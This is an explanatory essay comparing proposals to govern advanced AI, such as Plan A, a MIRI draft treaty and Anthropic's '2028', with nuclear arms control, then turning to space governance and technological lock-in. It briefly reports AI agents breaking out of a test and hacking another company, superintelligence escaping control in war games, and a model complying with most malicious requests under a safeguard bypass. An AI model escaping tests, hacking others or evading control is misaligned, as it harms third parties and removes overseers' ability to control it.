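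These safeguards have failed several times. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme alongside its inspected sites until 1991. The agency then obtained wider powers to look for undeclared sites. North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Still, nuclear weapons have spread less than President Kennedy feared in 1963. He thought 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and nine have them today. Inspections are only part of the reason, since American promises of protection also persuaded several allies not to build a bomb.

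The agency's record is only partly relevant to Plan A, because the treaty mainly restrains countries that don't have the bomb. The five countries that had tested one by 1967 could keep theirs. An AI agreement would have to restrain the two leading countries, so the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer comparison.

### How verified agreements end

New START came into force in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, and together they made 328 before Covid stopped the visits in March 2020. Russia refused to restart them in 2022, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation, blaming American support for Ukraine, a dispute unrelated to cheating on warheads. Both governments said they would stay within the limits, which remained in force without inspections until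 the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed only one extension, which they had already used, and it had no successor when it expired.

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 ended even though inspectors kept reporting that Iran was complying. Iran had agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent needed for a bomb. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 because he thought the terms were bad. One of his objections was that many of the limits would expire after 10 or 15 years. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and was enriching to 60 percent by 2021.

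The deal's negotiators had found a way around Baruch's veto problem. If a member complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto would restore the sanctions instead of blocking them. Britain, France and Germany used this clause in 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, but Russia and China refused to accept the result.

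Cheating sometimes ends a treaty. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, after 31 years, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Inspection matters in such cases, but better inspection would not have saved New START or the Iran deal.

The end of an AI agreement could be more dangerous than the end of a nuclear one. New START's expiry did not immediately change the size of the US and Russian arsenals. Under Plan A, chip factories would keep producing throughout the deal, so more compute would be available when it ended. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare that ten times as much compute might make AI research about three times faster, and a hundred times as much might make it ten times faster. At that tenfold speed, if superintelligence had been a year away when the deal began, it would be about five weeks away when the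 race restarted.

This is why Plan A includes a way to destroy the new data centres. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo describes chips that would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. He offers the data centres abroad as a cruder method for governments that don't trust the electronics. Under either method, researchers would keep what they had learned in the meantime.

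### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, has drafted an agreement that covers only AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or single steps of arithmetic.

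| Arithmetic used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, twenty times the maximum. People could keep using existing models, and the draft exempts narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

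Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. This threshold fits the training limits of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. If each chip does about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them need two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the higher one. A small company could therefore easily exceed the lower limit, but its chips would probably be out of date before it reached the higher one. In Plan A's first year, by comparison, inspectors would look for companies with more than about 2,800 H100-equivalents.

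Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of the inspectors' work.

The MIRI draft also restricts research, because a better algorithm can achieve the same result with less computing power. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, few enough for governments to interview. Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach by publishing research. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that this could be fatal if somebody discovered how to build superintelligence on modest hardware. The project replied that banning researchers from sharing ideas would make it harder for the public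 to judge whether AI was safe, though it was open to stricter rules if the political will appeared. Another participant pointed out that secrecy has a problem too, because if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of such a discovery and each could use it without the other knowing.

The MIRI agreement would take effect in stages. The United States and China would form the first executive council, which could later admit other powerful countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want every country to join. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and might face sanctions. If that failed, members could "disrupt, slow, or impede"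 a dangerous project, and the draft cites earlier interventions to stop the spread of weapons. Acheson's objection to Baruch applies here too, since nobody could do this to China or the United States without risking a war.

The halt might last for decades. It would end only when conditions had changed, for instance when alignment researchers had years of success behind them and broadly agreed on which methods worked. Plan A would also let its pause continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, according to 80,000 Hours, though it aims to finish by 2040. Under either plan, anyone who wanted to keep the restrictions could easily say the evidence wasn't good enough yet.

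Scher and colleagues think their limits would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them now, but concede that the political will is missing and that progress in AI would make the limits less effective. Their treaty has an advantage over Plan A because it is narrower. A halt would prevent much of the explosive growth that Plan A's permits, quotas and dividends are meant to manage, so the treaty can leave economic policy to each country.

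### The odds, by the planners' own estimate

Plan A does not expect governments to adopt it. Its original estimate of the chance was 3 to 15 percent, and 80,000 Hours gives 5 to 20 percent for Plan A "or something like it". In August Lawfare put the estimate at 18 percent, up from 15, after an incident in July in which OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The estimate for Plan D, the unrestrained race, fell from 30 to 20 percent.

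Friedman reports that the team gives the agreement roughly a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were constant, it would be about 6 percent a year, and the agreement would last 15 years on average, as long as New START did. The estimate therefore looks reasonable by the standards of nuclear treaties, and perhaps optimistic for an agreement that demands so much more.

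If the chance of adoption is 18 percent and the chance of survival is 52 percent, there is about a 9 percent chance that governments adopt Plan A and keep it in good order for ten years. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even with Plan A in place. He still prefers it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

It can be sensible to recommend something unlikely, but Friedman objects to Plan A's method. The plan is supposed to test a policy by working through it in detail, yet it assumes the political change on which everything else depends.

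### Whether both sides would want the deal

Both governments would have to prefer the agreement to the race at the same time. Kokotajlo concedes to 80,000 Hours that Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and think that time is on their side. He doesn't expect them to want a deal while they believe this. He thinks they will change their minds once they see more dangerous incidents or realise that America's advantage in chips will keep them behind. He suspects that the American government will be harder to persuade because it is ahead.

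Friedman objects that this treats China's disagreement as a lack of information. Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that foreign inspectors can examine. The critic who called Plan A half of a deal adds that China might not think it is losing. It trails the United States by perhaps eight months in AI models but leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation. The planners answered that the United States would have more reason to want an agreement if China caught up. That is probably true, but it means that each side tends to lose interest in a deal as the other gains it.

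Kokotajlo puts more weight on shocks. His team has run about 100 war games, and in quite a few of them the American and Chinese players agreed to shut down AI, but usually too late, after a superintelligence had escaped control. He also cites the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union went from enmity to daily cooperation after Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. The example shows how fast governments can change course in both directions. The alliance fell apart soon after the common enemy was gone, and Baruch presented his plan only 13 months after Germany surrendered.

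American law makes a lasting commitment difficult. Friedman points out that companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money, courts protect property and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, as Barack Obama did with Iran, but his successor cancelled that agreement without asking the Senate. Friedman argues that Plan A gives each country the other's strengths, so that the United States suddenly directs industry as China does and China becomes as open to auditors as the United States.

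### Whether the inspectors would be ready

Plan A requires about 99 percent of the world's AI compute to be declared and monitored within roughly three years. Friedman reports that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems don't exist, and core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Kokotajlo puts the cost of the first equipment at a few billion dollars, plus 0.1 to 1 percent of the price of each new data centre. That is cheap compared with what companies spend on chips, but more funding may not make up for the delays.

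If China's government doesn't know where all the smuggled chips in its country are, it can't prove to the United States that it isn't hiding them, and more inspectors wouldn't solve that problem. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the United States should therefore either enforce its limits on chip exports properly or repeal them.

The threat from hidden chips depends on how heavily AI research relies on compute. If Kokotajlo's rule of thumb works in both directions, a project with 1 percent of the world's compute would move at a tenth of full speed, so a year's work would take ten years. This agrees with Plan A's estimate for a secret project. But if cutting compute tenfold only halved the speed of research, the same project would move at a quarter of full speed and finish that work in four years, well before the plan's alignment research is due to end.

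Kokotajlo has a good answer to part of the worry about small hidden projects. If one could reach superintelligence quickly, the giant data centres of today's companies could do it in months, so the present race would be even more frightening. That strengthens the argument for some kind of control, but it doesn't make the inspections in Plan A any more likely to work.

Friedman would start with much less: notice to the other side of large projects, limited access to declared civilian data centres, shared tests for a few catastrophic abilities, crisis hotlines and, in return, some relief from export controls. Governments could reverse their concessions, and domestic laws would help the arrangement survive a change of leader. This might lead to Plan A after many years. The history of arms control supports this order. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, agreed their first limits on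 long-range missiles in 1972, and first allowed each other to inspect missile bases under a treaty they signed in 1987.

That took 24 years, far longer than Kokotajlo expects AI to take to automate its own research. If he is right, gradual diplomacy would be too slow unless something else slowed AI down first. The domestic rules he now favours as a first step might slow it, and he told Lawfare that they would also make a deal with China more likely. The United States can adopt such rules without another country's agreement, so on this point he and Friedman are closer than the dispute over Plan A suggests.

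### Settling disputes short of destruction

Plan A doesn't say who decides if Chinese auditors in an American data centre see a training method they consider dangerous and the Americans say it is safe. In the scenario, governments stop a method when most countries, weighted by bargaining power, think it is unsafe. The critic who called the plan half of a deal thinks this leaves out the main purpose of an agreement. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, created panels to judge trade disputes so that the stronger country wouldn't automatically win.

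The same critic sees a weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other has radar. Nobody has an equivalent alarm for AI, and experts would probably disagree about whether a dangerous breakthrough was happening. A government might also threaten to destroy data centres in a quarrel about something else, especially if its own economy depended less on AI. Friedman adds that exposed data centres could tempt a government to strike first in a crisis. Nuclear powers avoid this partly by hiding some of their weapons in submarines, whereas Plan A deliberately makes the data centres vulnerable.

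Kokotajlo accepts that the arrangement is rough. He told 80,000 Hours that governments would bargain and threaten, and that destroying data centres should harm the attacker so much that nobody would do it over a tariff. If Canada didn't want to host Chinese data centres, he would look for another country. His team invited critics to suggest better procedures and said that even without them, open research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present. This may be true once the agreement exists, but it is a weaker reply to the claim that governments won't sign, because few leaders would put much of their economy within a rival's reach without first knowing how disputes would be settled.

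Privacy is another sticking point. Plan A would cap compute at 100,000 H100-equivalents for AI services guaranteed to keep no record of what customers ask, 100 million for services with a partial guarantee, and 100 billion for services with none. If companies filled all three caps, about 99.9 percent of the compute would have no privacy guarantee. The planners replied that surveillance would be worse in a race, where fewer companies would control AI and the public would see less. They also said the plan could work with a much larger private share, which suggests that the limits on privacy are not essential to the deal.

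### Keeping a democratic lead

The main alternative to a bargain is for one side to stay ahead. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they act quickly. They would tighten controls on chip exports, stop Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), and spread American AI through their own economies and abroad.

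Anthropic argues that the Chinese Communist Party could use advanced AI to repress its own people and strengthen its army, and that a close race would push companies in both countries to cut corners on safety. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. In an American government test that used a common method of getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Anthropic also cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

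The figures are strong evidence that export controls have slowed China down, but not that the United States would use its lead for safety. An 18-month lead provides 18 months of extra safety research only if the leading companies are willing to slow down until the lead is gone, and Anthropic's American competitors might not let them. Anthropic would also gain commercially from restrictions on Chinese rivals.

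Anthropic supports safety talks with China but thinks they are most likely to succeed while the United States has a large advantage. Nuclear history, if anything, suggests the opposite. Baruch failed to get an agreement when America had the only atomic bombs, and the first limits on missiles came after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. Two cases prove little, and Stalin was an unusually difficult partner, but they suggest that the weaker side may prefer to catch up before it signs anything. Friedman expects Beijing to see a deal that keeps it behind the same way.

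Kokotajlo argues that the United States could slow down without giving up its lead. He told 80,000 Hours that Chinese companies get many of their methods from American ones, so slower progress in the United States would slow China too. Anthropic's complaints about distillation support his claim. It is uncertain how much China would slow, because Chinese companies also do original work and would have more reason to do it if there were less to copy.

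The two strategies have moved a little closer since May. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for governments to have the power to slow AI development and to coordinate this internationally. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed the petition.

### Where diplomacy stands

By early October 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, an item on Friedman's list. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says China is open to dialogue on AI safety and that Chinese and American experts still discuss the risks seriously.

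On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange is due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The incident channel is useful, but it resembles the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow much more than a treaty, because neither government has to count its chips, admit inspectors or slow anything down.

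The White House accord of 29 September is between President Trump and six American technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no foreign government has signed it. It could still help a later treaty if companies got used to outside auditors, though an auditor invited by a company is very different from one sent by a rival state.

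China has put more effort into institutions with many members. It proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025 and launched it with its partners a year later. The United Nations has a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI, and it scheduled its first global dialogue on AI governance for Geneva in July 2026. The United States voted against appointing the panel. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can impose limits on a country. But they could help governments agree on what counts as a dangerous system, which any treaty's inspectors would need to know before starting work.

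## What has international planning achieved in space?

Governments have agreed on some basic rules for space and built one large station together, but they have never followed a common plan for where to go next. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, signed before any astronaut had landed on the Moon, bars countries from claiming it. The treaty doesn't settle who may keep what they mine, and few countries joined a later one that tried to. The United States and China now lead separate lunar programmes, and the American one depends on landers that private companies have yet to finish.

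### Claiming the crater and taking the ice

The Outer Space Treaty (formally the United Nations' *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*) had 116 members at the start of 2025, according to the UN space office's table *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (UNOOSA, 2025). It forbids countries to claim the Moon or any other body in space by declaring sovereignty, using it or occupying it. Members can't put nuclear weapons in orbit or build military bases on the Moon, though conventional weapons in orbit remain legal. The rules also cover private companies, whose governments must authorise and supervise their missions.

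The Outer Space Treaty lets every country use space freely but doesn't mention mining, and its wording can be read as either allowing or forbidding it. A 2015 American law lets citizens own what they extract there, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Supporters compare mining to fishing, since no country owns the high seas but a crew owns its catch. Critics reply that the treaty forbids appropriation "by means of use" and requires countries to use space for everyone's benefit.

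Suppose a crater near the Moon's south pole holds 1,000 tonnes of ice that machines can reach, and a company removes 100 tonnes a year. On the American reading, the company never owns the crater, but after ten years it has taken all the ice that made the crater valuable. The comparison with fishing is weak here because the ice, unlike fish, doesn't replenish.

Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) points out that no court or police force enforces the treaty. A country that expects its mission to interfere with another country's must consult that country first, but doesn't need its consent. Members can visit one another's bases on the Moon if they give notice and allow visits in return. No bases exist yet, but these visits could become a useful form of inspection once they do. Any member can leave the treaty with a year's notice.

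No government has claimed the Moon, though Colombia still maintains that a stretch of orbit above the country is its territory, as a declaration in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* shows. But countries have given up very little by keeping the Outer Space Treaty, because nobody has yet been able to make money from the Moon. The treaty's record is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if lunar ice became valuable. In 2024, after American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

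### Why the Moon Agreement attracted so few countries

The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further by making the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind" and ruling out ownership of anything still in the ground. Members agreed to set up an international regime when mining was about to become feasible. It would share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for poorer countries and for those that had contributed to exploration.

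The United Nations' official record, *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*, lists 17 parties, including Australia, Mexico, the Netherlands, Pakistan and Türkiye. None of them has landed a spacecraft on the Moon. France and India signed the agreement but never ratified it, and Saudi Arabia withdrew in January 2024.

LegaCarta's *Agreement governing the Activities of States on the Moon* attributes the absence of the United States and Russia mainly to the phrase about common heritage. Countries that joined had to promise to share before anyone had decided how much. A mine that would be profitable if the regime took 10 percent of the proceeds might be unprofitable at 60 percent. Countries without rockets gave up almost nothing by joining, but the countries with rockets, which the agreement most needed, had the least reason to sign because they gave up a real advantage. Plan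 A reduces this problem by setting the shares of compute in advance and giving the largest ones to the countries that could wreck the deal.

Governments are still discussing space mining. In 2026, a working group on the subject was about to start another round of talks, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*.

Countries have done much better with radio. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates radio frequencies, has 194 members. In November 2026 its highest body adopted its first resolution on lunar exploration, which China, Russia and Brazil had proposed. Global Times' *ITU adopts first-ever resolution on spectrum use for lunar exploration* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper, presents this as a breakthrough for China, although the resolution mainly calls for technical studies. Two missions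 that use the same frequency can ruin each other's signals, so both gain from a common plan, whereas a rule for sharing ice takes something from whoever gets there first.

### How fifteen governments built a space station

The International Space Station is the largest structure governments have built together in space, and people have lived aboard it since November 2000. President Reagan proposed an American-led station in 1984, and Canada, Japan and several European countries joined. NASA expected it to cost $8 billion. By 1993 the agency had spent about $11 billion without launching any of it, and the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling the project.

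The Clinton administration then invited Russia to join, which had more experience of long stays in orbit than any other country. The administration also wanted to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to countries trying to build missiles.

After Russia joined the space station project, the partners chose an orbit that rockets from the Russian launch site in Kazakhstan could reach, which reduced the load that the American space shuttle could carry there. The Russian living quarters arrived more than two years late because the Russian government was short of money. But Russian capsules kept the station staffed after the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, until the shuttle flew again, and for nearly nine years after the shuttle retired in 2011.

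Fifteen governments signed the final agreement in 1998. Each partner owns the modules it provides and applies its own law inside them. Russia runs its own part of the station. The other partners split the shared running costs of the rest, along with crew time and other resources, in fixed proportions:

| Partner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 76.6% |
| Japan | 12.8% |
| Europe | 8.3% |
| Canada | 2.3% |

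The station's partners pay mostly in equipment and services. If the shared costs came to $1 billion in a year, Europe would owe $83 million, which it could cover by flying cargo to the station. ITER has fared much worse, though its members also contribute components instead of cash. One likely reason is that no ITER member is in charge of overall management, as the United States is under the station agreement. Even so, assembling the station took until 2011, when NASA had hoped to finish by about 2004.

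The European Space Agency has put the total cost of the International Space Station for all partners at around €100 billion. That figure includes years of operation and reflects a different design, so it is not directly comparable with the original $8 billion estimate, but the estimate was clearly far too low.

Work on the station continued after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, although Russia suspended New START over the war. Russian engines provide much of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit, and American solar panels supply most of its electricity, so neither country could easily leave without losing its own investment. Plan A's data centres abroad would also make each side vulnerable, but through machines that could be destroyed rather than equipment that both need every day. The station's arrangement seems more likely to survive a dispute.

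Russia has committed to the International Space Station only until 2028, and the other partners until 2030. In 2024 NASA hired SpaceX, for up to $843 million, to build a craft that will push the station into a remote part of the ocean in early 2031. Some American senators want to keep the station until 2032. The partners have not agreed to build a joint successor. NASA hopes to rent space on commercial stations, and Russia plans a station of its own. China, which was never a partner, already has a station called Tiangong.

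### A roadmap nobody has to follow

In 2007, fourteen space agencies, including the American, Russian and Chinese ones, set up a group to coordinate exploration beyond Earth orbit. The group published the first Global Exploration Roadmap in 2011 and revised it most recently in 2024. Agencies use it to compare plans, find gaps and look for missions they could share, but it isn't binding.

The roadmap has mostly followed the plans of the United States, the country with the largest space budget. The 2011 edition offered two routes to Mars, one by way of an asteroid and the other by way of the Moon. The United States had recently given up its plan to return to the Moon. President Trump restored that plan in December 2017, and the edition published a month later dropped the asteroid and made the Moon the next destination for astronauts.

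The Gateway, a small station planned for lunar orbit, shows the risk of relying on an international plan that nobody can enforce. Europe, Japan and Canada were already working on parts when the White House proposed cancelling the project in 2025, and NASA has since shifted its focus to a base on the lunar surface. The chip industry's roadmap had no enforcement either, but companies that met its targets could sell their products, while a space agency may build its part on time only after its partner's government has lost interest in the project.

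### The Artemis Accords and the Chinese–Russian station

Two groupings now organise most of the work on the Moon. The United States and seven other countries launched the Artemis Accords, a set of principles, in 2020. China and Russia announced their International Lunar Research Station the following year.

| | Artemis | International Lunar Research Station |
|---|---|---|
| Members in late 2026 | 78 signatories of the Accords | 16 countries, including Russia and China, and two international organisations, by Russia's count |
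| What members accept | Non-binding principles | Cooperation on a particular base |
| Next steps for astronauts | Test of landers in Earth orbit in 2027, landing in 2028 | China's own landing before 2030 |
| Permanent base | NASA has begun hiring companies to supply it | Basic version by 2035, full version by 2045 |

NASA welcomed Vietnam as the 78th signatory of the Artemis Accords in October. Signing requires little of a government. SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* lists ten principles, including openness, emergency help and control of debris, and notes that they cover only governments' civil activities, not companies or armed forces. According to NASA, since 2024 the signatories have had a formal working method with two main meetings a year, and have agreed on recommendations for sharing data and avoiding interference.

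The Accords adopt the American view that extracting resources isn't in itself a claim to territory. According to The Australia Today's *Who Will Own the Moon?*, they also encourage safety zones around operations. These make sense because a landing rocket throws up dust that could damage nearby machines. But a zone two kilometres in radius covers about 12.6 square kilometres, and the best sites near the south pole, where sunlight is almost constant, may be much smaller. The first country to reach such a site could therefore keep others away without claiming it.

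China and Russia count the members of their station differently. Interfax's *К российско-китайскому проекту по созданию базы на Луне присоединились 14 стран* gives the Russian total from October as 18 countries and organisations. Guangming Online's *How is China exploring space together with the world?* (2026) gave 17 in November. Farahani, in *چین از سایر کشورها دعوت کرد*, dates the same figure to April 2025, so the Chinese count may be out of date. China hopes eventually to attract 50 countries.

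Russia's main contribution would be a nuclear power station, which it plans to deliver in three launches between 2033 and 2035. According to Space Daily's *Russia has committed to a joint lunar power station with China* (2026), Russia has tried to land on the Moon only once since 1976, and that craft crashed in 2023. Given that record, China would be wise to have another source of electricity.

The two groupings overlap. De Zwart's *Space race* lists Serbia among the station's participants, and Serbia has also signed the Accords. Russia's space agency named Türkiye as a station partner in 2024. Türkiye is also a party to the Moon Agreement and, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye joins Artemis Accords, plans Moon mission for 2027*, became the 71st signatory of the Accords. It would have trouble meeting all of these commitments if large-scale mining began. They don't flatly contradict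 one another, however, because the Moon Agreement's ban on ownership covers resources still in the ground.

Rival programmes can protect against a mistake if they try different approaches, but these two offer only limited protection. De Zwart notes that their plans are very similar and that both include bases near the south pole, so a discovery that made the pole unsuitable would set both back.

### How far companies set the pace

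NASA owned the Apollo Moon landers, but it now buys landings as a service from SpaceX and Blue Origin, whose founders, Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos, have their own ambitions in space. NASA once planned for Artemis III to land on the Moon in 2024, but the mission will now test the companies' landers in Earth orbit in 2027. If the landers aren't ready, NASA and its 77 fellow signatories can't keep to the landing date.

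The companies' own plans are no more dependable. In 2017 Musk aimed to send people to Mars in 2024. In February 2026 he said SpaceX would first build a city on the Moon, perhaps within ten years. He could change the destination without the agreement of any government, including those that had prepared for Mars.

Companies still depend on public money. Miller (2024), in *Space Futures and Governance Workshop 2024*, reports that landing one kilogram on the Moon costs about $1.2 million, so landing a ten-tonne module would cost about $12 billion. Mesazhi's *NASA do të ngrejë një bazë në hënë*, an Albanian news report, gives $10 billion as the value of NASA's ten-year contract with eight companies to supply its base. High prices keep customers away, so companies get little of the practice that would lower prices. Larger landers should bring the price down, but for now governments are the main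 customers.

The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* argues that practical power will pass to whoever runs the fuel depots, docking queues and communication relays. That may well happen once traffic is heavy. Until then, governments have a simpler means of control, because the Outer Space Treaty makes them responsible for authorising every private mission. The United States could slow most private expansion through its own licences without waiting for a global plan, though it would risk China going ahead.

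### Whether more settlements mean more danger

Some writers think a plan matters far more for settling other star systems, because the settlers would be hard to call back. Spreading out protects humanity against local disasters. If each of ten settlements independently has a 10 percent chance of being destroyed, the chance of losing all ten is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

A disaster that spreads reverses this result. If each settlement has a 10 percent chance of causing one, and any one would destroy the rest, the chance of losing everything is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. With N settlements and a chance p for each, the formula is

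1 − (1 − p)^N.

For ten million settlements, each with a one-in-a-million chance, the result is above 99.99 percent.

One such disaster could be vacuum decay, in which an experiment disturbs the basic state of empty space and creates a bubble that expands at the speed of light and destroys all matter it reaches. Nobody knows whether this is possible. Forethought also warns that, without planning, settlers might waste the energy of whole stars racing one another to claim more, or a cruel society might create enormous suffering while its neighbours were unable to intervene.

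Forethought calls it statistically inevitable that some settlement will eventually go wrong in one of these ways. This follows only if p is above zero and the settlements behave independently. If physics rules out vacuum decay, ten million settlements are as safe from it as one. Settlements that carried similar AI systems or came to share values might also all avoid the experiment. The argument is a good reason to learn more physics before launching probes to the stars, but we can't yet tell from it what rules the probes should carry.

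### An AI enforcer on every probe

Forethought's solution is the nightwatchman, the AI enforcer that Plan A's space supplement mentions. It would have to remain stronger than everyone else in its star system. It would watch heavy industry and the building of new superintelligences, stop prohibited experiments, and let a probe leave only if it carried a copy of the nightwatchman. Otherwise settlers could live as they liked, and they could ask it to enforce contracts with people in other systems.

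This would require extensive surveillance, probably of every large industrial site. A government could use the same equipment to find political dissidents, and Forethought wouldn't trust any current government with it. Nobody today can give strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only a narrow code, and without them Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal.

Making the code hard to change helps prevent anyone from rewriting it to seize power, but it could also leave the settlers stuck with a mistake forever. Forethought suggests delaying the probes until people have thought carefully about the rules. Waiting has little downside at present, since nobody can build either the probes or the enforcers. Forethought also considers having the enforcers switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe has carried galaxies too far apart for settlers in one to harm those in another.

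### How far an order can travel

A radio signal reaches the Moon in just over a second, so officials on Earth could supervise a lunar base almost as closely as a station in orbit. The Space Review puts the delay to Mars at roughly 4 to 24 minutes each way. A crew there with a broken airlock would wait 8 to 48 minutes for an answer, which is too long, so people or machines on Mars would need authority to act without waiting for Earth.

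The Space Review concludes that no single capital could govern across such distances in any ordinary sense. This is probably too strong for Mars. Britain governed Australia when letters took months to arrive. London couldn't manage emergencies there, but it could appoint governors and make laws. A government on Earth could do the same for Mars, and its messages would arrive much faster.

Even the nearest other star is more than four light years away, so asking a question and getting an answer would take over eight years. Forethought suggests that everyone might vote on changes to the enforcers' code. For a settlement 1,000 light years away, the proposal would take 1,000 years to arrive, the votes another 1,000 to return, and the result 1,000 more to reach the settlers. Warnings would be just as slow. If scientists near Earth discovered a new way to trigger a disaster, the settlers could make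 the same discovery centuries before the warning reached their enforcer.

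## What happens if the chosen roadmap is wrong?

If people can leave a bad roadmap easily, they lose some time and money, as the chip companies did when they gave up on 157-nanometre light. The damage is much greater when each year on the wrong path makes it harder to leave. This is called lock-in, and it can happen with or without a planner. With most technologies, the worst result is a clumsy product that lasts for decades. A plan for AI and space also involves choices that might last as long as civilisation does, so it matters whether planning makes permanent mistakes more or less likely.

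### How an early lead becomes permanent

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur showed how chance can decide which technology wins. In his model, two technologies, A and B, do the same job. Customers arrive one at a time, buy whichever is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and nobody knows who will arrive next. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people use it, because engineers learn from experience or users benefit from a shared standard.

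Suppose the values are as follows.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Customer who prefers A | 10 + 2 for each earlier buyer of A | 5 + 2 for each earlier buyer of B |
| Customer who prefers B | 5 + 2 for each earlier buyer of A | 10 + 2 for each earlier buyer of B |

At first, everyone buys what they prefer. Then, by chance, A gets three more buyers than B. For the next customer who prefers B, A's lead is worth 6 points and her own preference only 5, so she buys A, and so does everyone after her.

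*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the contest as a random walk between two barriers. With these numbers, if A leads by x buyers, its chance of winning is

(x + 3)/6.

A starts with a 50 percent chance of winning the contest. If the first customer happens to prefer A, that chance rises to 67 percent, and if the second does too, it rises to 83 percent. On average the contest is over after nine customers, but the first three decide it in one case out of four.

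The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 with each buyer, and B is worth 6 and gains 3. The first customer buys A, and so does everyone else, because B never gets the buyers it needs to improve. After 20 sales A is worth 30, but B would have been worth 66 after the same number.

Arthur also concluded that lock-in is hard to undo with ordinary taxes and subsidies. In the first example, when A leads by three, a subsidy of just over 1 point is enough for the next customer who prefers B to choose B. When A leads by 50, the subsidy has to be more than 95 points.

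Many markets don't work like this. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the article, gives the example of hydroelectric power. Engineers use the best dam sites first, so each new dam costs more than the last, and other sources of electricity keep a share of the market.

People can also escape lock-in if enough of them move together. *Path Dependence* explains that a railway gains from using the same track gauge as the lines it connects to, so no company wants to change alone. But in 1886, railway companies across the American South agreed on a date and moved one rail inward on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days. Sweden's government switched the whole country from driving on the left to the right one morning in 1967, although 83 percent of voters had opposed the change in 1955.

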